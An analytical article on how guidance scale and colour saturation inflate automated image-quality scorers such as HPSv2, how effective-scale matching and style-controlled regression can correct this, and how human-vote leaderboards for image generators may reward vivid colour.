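A generator can benefit from a scorer's bias even if it was never trained on that scorer. Raising its guidance scale, which strengthens colours as well as the match to the prompt, can increase HPSv2 scores about as much as a newly published generation method does. Leaderboards that use human votes avoid the scorers' errors, but their rankings may still reflect a generator's colour style as well as its skill.

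### How guidance strengthens colour

A diffusion generator starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step. With classifier-free guidance, the standard way to make the picture follow a prompt, the generator estimates the noise twice per step, with the prompt and without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

ε = ε_without + ω × (ε_with − ε_without)

Here ω is the guidance scale. At ω = 1 the generator uses the estimate made with the prompt. At ω = 5.5 it moves 5.5 times as far from the estimate made without the prompt. If the prompt is "a red bus", the difference between the two estimates includes whatever distinguishes red buses from other pictures, so a high scale makes the bus easier to recognise and the red stronger.

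The strong colours also have a more general cause. In *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (2024), Sadat, Hilliges and Weber split the guidance update into two parts, one parallel to the generator's current prediction of the finished picture and one perpendicular to it. Adding the parallel part only multiplies the predicted picture by a constant. If the pixel values are centred on middle grey, this has the same effect as turning up a simple contrast control, which also raises saturation.

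The multiplier grows with the scale ω. If each unit of scale above 1 adds a parallel part equal to 10% of the prediction, the multiplier is 1.45 at ω = 5.5 and 2.9 at ω = 20. This is a simplification, because Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture and later steps can undo some of the change.

Sadat and colleagues' method, adaptive projected guidance (APG), removes or shrinks the parallel part. They report better saturation measurements than with ordinary guidance, with almost no extra computation. *Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales* (2025) adds the same projection to another guidance method and reports more realistic colours, though the evidence is example pictures.

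### Higher scores from one setting

*Guidance Matters* reports that raising the guidance scale from 5.5 to 15 in Stable Diffusion XL added 1.12 points to the HPSv2 score for an astronaut prompt.

On 100 Pick-a-Pic prompts, ordinary guidance had an average score of 28.51 at a scale of 5.5 and 29.30 at about 15. The best of eight alternative guidance methods averaged 29.31. Someone who compared that method only with ordinary guidance at 5.5 would report a gain of 0.80 points, although raising the scale of ordinary guidance to about 15 gives a gain of 0.79.

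These averages may be unreliable. Ordinary guidance at about 13.5 averaged only 28.80, which doesn't fit a smooth rise, and the results for two different sets of prompts are identical to the last digit, so at least one set of results must be wrong. The win rates are better evidence because they differ between the prompt sets as expected.

### Finding the effective guidance scale

A new guidance method may raise the guidance scale without saying so. To detect this, the researchers compute how far the method moves the noise estimate in the direction of ordinary guidance. Let Δ be the guidance direction and u the method's whole update:

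Δ = ε_with − ε_without

u = ε_method − ε_without

Projecting u onto Δ gives the effective guidance scale:

ω_e = (u · Δ) / (Δ · Δ)

Whatever remains, u − ω_e × Δ, is perpendicular to the guidance direction, so no setting of the ordinary scale could produce it.

Here is an example with two numbers in place of a whole picture. Suppose the estimate is (1, 1) without the prompt and (3, 2) with it, so Δ = (2, 1). A new method produces the estimate (18, 12), so u = (17, 11). Then

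ω_e = (17 × 2 + 11 × 1) / (2² + 1²) = 45 / 5 = 9

The remainder is (17, 11) − 9 × (2, 1) = (−1, 2). Even if the developer set the scale to 5.5, the method effectively uses a scale of 9 plus a small change of its own. A fair comparison is therefore with ordinary guidance at a scale of 9, which gives the estimate (19, 10).

The researchers average ω_e over all the steps and run ordinary guidance at that constant value, which ignores timing. A method that uses a scale of 17 for the first half of the steps and 1 for the second half averages 9, but it may produce quite different pictures from a constant scale of 9. A method could therefore beat its constant-guidance baseline just by applying the same amount of guidance at better moments.

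### Win rates after matching

The table shows how often HPSv2 scored each method's picture above one made with ordinary guidance, first at the default scale of 5.5 and then at the method's effective scale. The scales shown are for the Pick-a-Pic prompts. HPD is a set of 3,200 prompts from the dataset behind HPSv2.

| Method | Effective scale | Pick-a-Pic: default → matched | HPD: default → matched |
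|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 13.5 | 90% → 74% | 91% → 72% |
| CFG++ | 8.9 | 82% → 68% | 83% → 66% |
| SAG | 8.1 | 75% → 59% | 80% → 64% |
| TDG | 8.3 | 62% → 48% | 67% → 47% |
| PAG | 6.0 | 61% → 48% | 68% → 65% |
| SEG | 6.1 | 60% → 56% | 70% → 66% |
| FreeU | 7.5 | 52% → 42% | 63% → 50% |
| APG | 15.1 | 20% → 20% | 18% → 19% |

CFG++ still wins after matching, but by much less. Its win rate fell by 14 points on Pick-a-Pic, which could partly be chance, since a win rate from 100 prompts has a standard error of 4 or 5 points. But it fell about as much on HPD, a larger set where the standard errors are below 1 point, so chance can't explain that fall. PAG's effective scale is barely above the default, and its win rate fell by only about 3 points on HPD, so its 13-point fall on Pick-a-Pic is probably mostly noise.

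The researchers designed TDG (transcendent diffusion guidance) to show how easily a method can exploit the scores. It replaces half the words or word pieces in the prompt with blanks, makes a third noise estimate from this weakened prompt, and pushes the picture away from that estimate. They searched for the settings with the highest HPSv2 win rate against ordinary guidance. TDG then won 62% to 67% of comparisons on three sets of prompts, which would look like a publishable improvement. After matching, it won only 47% to 50%.

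Matching also lowered some methods' win rates under HPSv3. TDG's fell from 59% to 49% and Z-Sampling's from 79% to 67%, but CFG++'s only went from 55% to 54%. The results also vary by generator. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, Z-Sampling won just 40% of HPSv2 comparisons on Pick-a-Pic prompts even before matching, so its 90% with Stable Diffusion XL is weak evidence about newer generators.

### Better colour, or a better match to the prompt?

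Part of the rise in HPSv2 score with stronger guidance is probably justified, because the images also match the prompt more closely, which a scorer should reward. On GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, ordinary guidance scored 55.8% at a scale of 5.5 and between 56.1% and 59.6% at the higher scales tested.

On the HPD prompts, matching the guidance scale lowered the eight methods' win rates by about 11 points on average under HPSv2 and 7 under ImageReward. It raised them by about 3 under the LAION predictor, which scores images without the prompt and tended to give ordinary guidance lower scores at higher scales. Because this predictor can't measure how well an image matches the prompt, the researchers are too generous in calling its evaluation fair on the basis of this result. The result does suggest that strongly guided pictures don't simply look better.

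The researchers contradict themselves about PickScore. Their plot shows it as one of two scorers whose scores do not keep rising as the guidance scale increases from 5.5 to 20, but their discussion lists it with HPSv2 and ImageReward as strongly affected. The win rates put it in between, with an average fall of about 4 points on HPD and about 1 on Pick-a-Pic. PickScore may rise with a moderate increase in guidance and then level off. Its average on Pick-a-Pic rose from 22.50 at the default scale to 22.64 at 8.9, and was 22.61 at about 15.

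HPSv2 responds to saturation alone, as the resaturated MS-COCO photographs showed, but nobody has measured how much of the rise in its score with guidance comes from colour. One could take a picture made at a guidance scale of 15, reduce its saturation to match the one made at 5.5, and score it again. If the astronaut picture then lost 0.4 of its 1.12-point lead, colour would account for roughly a third of that lead.

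The larger gap is that *Guidance Matters* has no human judgements, even in its appendices. The claim that quality declined rests mainly on the researchers' view of example pictures. FID, a measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, offers some support. On 30,000 MS-COCO captions, it rose (worsened) from 13.6 at the default scale to 14.2 and 16.1 in two runs at higher scales, while HPSv2 scores also rose. But FID compares whole collections of pictures and doesn't measure which ones people prefer. If people did prefer a scale of 9 to one of 5.5, a method with an undisclosed scale of 9 would produce better pictures. The matched comparison would still correctly show no advantage for the method, because anyone could get the same improvement by raising the scale.

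### Does APG lose because of its colours?

APG won only 20%, 22% and 18% of HPSv2 comparisons on the three sets of prompts. The researchers conclude that HPSv2 penalises APG for reducing oversaturation. That would be a serious distortion, because APG was designed to reduce oversaturation.

Matching the guidance scale doesn't test this explanation. At an effective scale of 15, APG's pictures should still be less saturated than those from ordinary guidance at 15, because APG removes the part of the update that multiplies the colours. The two sets may also differ in other ways, and the comparison tables don't report their saturation.

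The average scores are also hard to reconcile with the win rates. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, APG averaged 28.70 under HPSv2, above the 28.51 for ordinary guidance, even though it won only 20% of comparisons. This could happen if APG lost narrowly on most prompts and won by a lot on a few, but all five scorers show a mismatch like this. The LAION predictor gave APG a lower average and a 56% win rate, while the other four gave it higher averages and win rates below 50%. An error in one of the tables seems more likely than the same coincidence under all five scorers.

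Results for an older generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, are more consistent. APG had a lower average HPSv2 score than ordinary guidance and won 11% and 16% of comparisons on two sets of prompts. HPSv2 therefore probably does score APG lower, at least on that generator, but it is unclear whether colour is the reason. APG did better under HPSv3, winning 44% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion XL. Asking people to choose between images made with APG and ordinary guidance at the same scale would show whether HPSv2's lower scores for APG are wrong.

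### Public leaderboards

A leaderboard of human votes records a mild preference for vivid pictures as mild, while a scorer such as HPSv2 can exaggerate it. But the ranking could still mislead readers who take it as a measure of technical skill, because a company can gain votes by adjusting its generator's colours.

The best-known of these leaderboards is run by Arena, formerly LMArena. A user enters a prompt, sees pictures from two generators and picks one. Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and reports ratings on a scale where a lead of d points corresponds to a win probability of

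1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

On this scale, a generator preferred in 55% of direct comparisons leads by 35 points. In LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* ranking of 12 October 2025, which used 3.2 million votes, only 30 points separated the first entry from the sixth. A mild preference for one generator's colours could therefore move it several places. Companies advertise their rankings. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a gain of 79 points over the previous version, equivalent to winning 61% of direct comparisons.

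Detail may affect the ranking too. The October 2025 list had three entries for ByteDance's Seedream 4, rated 1144, 1134 and 1118. The names of the two higher entries include "2k" and "high-res", so resolution may explain part of the gap, though the list doesn't include a description of how the entries differ. Human voters can see fine texture that a scorer with a 224-pixel input never receives. A leaderboard and a scorer could rate the same generator differently simply because they evaluate different versions of its pictures.

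The best evidence that a taste unrelated to skill can distort a ranking comes from a study of faces, not colours. Mannering and colleagues had 47 people rank faces that they believed were all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. The researchers used these choices to simulate 10,000 leaderboards. When they matched attractive generated faces against less attractive real ones, the generated faces led by about 124 points, a 67% win rate. When they matched attractive real faces against somewhat less attractive generated ones, the real faces led by only about 12 points. The two leads aren't directly comparable because the gap in attractiveness was much larger in the first case (34 points on a 100-point scale, against 10 in the second). The effect would probably be weaker on a real leaderboard, which covers many subjects.

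Changing the question narrowed the lead in the first match-up slightly, from 131 points when people ranked by aesthetic preference to 117 when they ranked by image fidelity. Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, asks separately which picture looks better overall and which looks less weird or unnatural for its style. Asking both questions could show when people prefer an oversaturated picture overall but find it less natural.

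There is no clear sign that any major leaderboard adjusts for image style. Artificial Analysis launched a second ranking in 2024 with over 45,000 votes and described it only as based on human preferences. In early 2026, Arena introduced seven categories of prompt, such as portraits and photorealistic images, and a filter that removed about 15% of prompts as unsuitable. Rankings depend on what people ask for. One version of Qwen-Image, for example, was 13th overall but 6th for portraits. But within a category, votes for better colour still can't be distinguished from votes for better anatomy.

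Entries in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* from late April to October 2026 describe no adjustment for colour or detail. In May 2026, Arena corrected its text, vision, search and document rankings for two voting biases, including one towards the answer on the left, but didn't list the image ranking among them. The October 2025 image page had an unexplained button labelled "Remove Style Control". It may have been left over from the text leaderboard, which has such a control, but it's also possible that the image ranking once had one.

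### Matching settings and colours

The simplest correction is to compare generators at several guidance scales and report the scores at each one. If generator A scores above generator B at every scale, the choice of scale can't explain the result. If A scores higher only when its scale is 12 and B's is 5, the difference in scale can probably explain it. Using the same scale doesn't guarantee equal colours, since a scale of 7 may oversaturate one generator's images and suit another's. Many commercial generators also don't let users change the guidance scale, so this approach can't be used with them.

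A researcher can match the colours instead. Suppose the pixels are on average 40 units from the grey of the same brightness in picture A, and 60 units in picture B. Multiplying these distances by 1.25 in A and 0.83 in B brings both averages to about 50, and the scorer then compares the adjusted pictures. The adjustment can't restore detail already lost to clipping, so the flat petals of an oversaturated flower become paler but stay flat.

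Matching saturation can also spoil colour that one generator got right. For "a harbour in thick fog", a correct picture is grey, and raising its saturation to match a sunny harbour would make it worse. A safer option is to leave the pictures unedited and compare only pairs whose saturation is already close, for example within 0.02. This discards much of the data, and the remaining pairs may not be typical.

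### Regression on pixel measures

Regression keeps all the pairs and estimates the effect of colour alongside the strength of each generator. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) did this for Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard of text models, by adding the length and formatting of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model. For images, this gives a version of the regression suggested earlier for training choices, with a strength β for each generator and s for saturation:

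log( P(A wins) / P(B wins) ) = (β_A − β_B) + γ × (s_A − s_B)

Here γ is the effect of saturation on votes.

Suppose B beats A in 55% of votes, so the log-odds of A winning are −0.20. B's pictures are more saturated by 0.10 on average, and the regression gives γ = 4. Colour then contributes 4 × (−0.10) = −0.40, so with equal saturation A would lead by 0.20 and win 55% of the votes, reversing the ranking. γ can be measured only if the saturation gap varies from pair to pair. If B's picture were exactly 0.10 more saturated for every prompt, votes between these two generators couldn't separate the effect of B's colours from that of its other qualities.

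Such corrections can noticeably change a ranking. On Chatbot Arena, adjusting for length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. Length had a much larger effect than formatting, with a coefficient of 0.249 compared with at most 0.031 for headers, lists and bold text.

The formula for length may not suit colour. LMSYS divided the difference between two answers' lengths by their sum, so 20 extra words count for more in a short answer than in a long one. Applied to saturation, this would make the step from 0.1 to 0.2 count three times as much as the step from 0.4 to 0.5, for no obvious reason. As with the training choices, the regression also needs a squared term, in case viewers' liking rises with saturation and then falls.

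LMSYS also warns that its analysis is observational and that longer answers may really be better. Similarly, if better generators draw sunlit scenes more convincingly and these scenes are colourful, the regression may attribute some of the generators' skill to saturation and correct too much. Randomly changing the saturation of some pictures before people vote would avoid this, since the changes would be unrelated to the generator's skill.

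Researchers can correct a scorer in much the same way. Mannering and colleagues adjusted scores for facial attractiveness A with

adjusted score = score + b₀ × A + b₁

They chose b₀ and b₁ so that the adjusted score would contain as little information as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the original score. For each generator, they fitted the values on 1,000 pictures and tested them on 9,000 others. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Replacing attractiveness with saturation would give a similar correction for colour.

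A low correlation doesn't prove that the adjusted scores are better. If people like somewhat stronger colours, removing the whole effect of colour will make a scorer worse at predicting their choices. The aim should be to reduce the effect to the size it has in human preferences.

Reporting the pixel measures beside the score takes almost no effort and is easier than any of these corrections. A table could list each generator's mean saturation, contrast and sharpness next to its HPSv2 score, with sharpness measured after resizing. If a new version gained half a point and its saturation rose from 0.35 to 0.50, readers would know to look for a colour effect, though not how much of the gain came from colour. Such a table would have made APG's results much easier to interpret.

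### Scorers trained on older generators

Even with matched colours, a scorer can misrank generators that are newer than its training data. *HPSv3++* illustrates this with a row of pictures from different generators, arranged from low to high quality. HPSv3 gives high scores to some poor or off-topic pictures and underrates some good ones. The developers chose this example, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

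Their accuracy tests are more informative. They rebuilt HPSv3 on a newer vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, and tested it on human choices between pictures from Qwen-Image, a generator absent from HPSv3's training data. The last row shows the same network after further training on Qwen-Image pairs.

| Scorer | Older test pairs (HPDv3) | Qwen-Image, aesthetics | Qwen-Image, match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
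| Original HPSv3 | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3 rebuilt on Qwen3-VL | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| Rebuilt, plus Qwen-Image pairs | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |

The additional pairs raised accuracy on Qwen-Image by 7.5 points for aesthetics and 12.4 points for match to the prompt, but barely changed accuracy on the older pairs. Familiarity with the generator therefore affects accuracy. The original HPSv3 lost only two to four points on the new pairs, but the true drop is probably larger, because the data cleaning favoured HPSv3's existing preferences.

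These tests compare pictures from the same generator, so they can't show whether a scorer ranks Qwen-Image correctly against Stable Diffusion XL. They also can't measure the effect of guidance, since every Qwen-Image picture used a scale of 4.

The final version of HPSv3++ learns to compare generators in a second round of training. Its developers generated pictures for about 12,000 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and Qwen-Image, then trained the model to rank pictures from different generators. Nobody annotated these pictures, so the developers presumably treated the stronger generator's picture as the better one. Part of the network also estimates the generator's capability from the picture.

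This round raised accuracy on the older test pairs from 76.5% to 86.7%. Many of those pairs come from two different generators, so recognising the stronger one would help HPSv3++ predict people's choices. But if Qwen-Image has a typical colour palette or skin texture, HPSv3++ could develop a new bias towards that look, and an older generator that imitated it would score higher without producing better images. Testing HPSv3++ on pairs where people preferred the older generator's picture would show whether its scores depend on the quality of the picture or on which generator made it.
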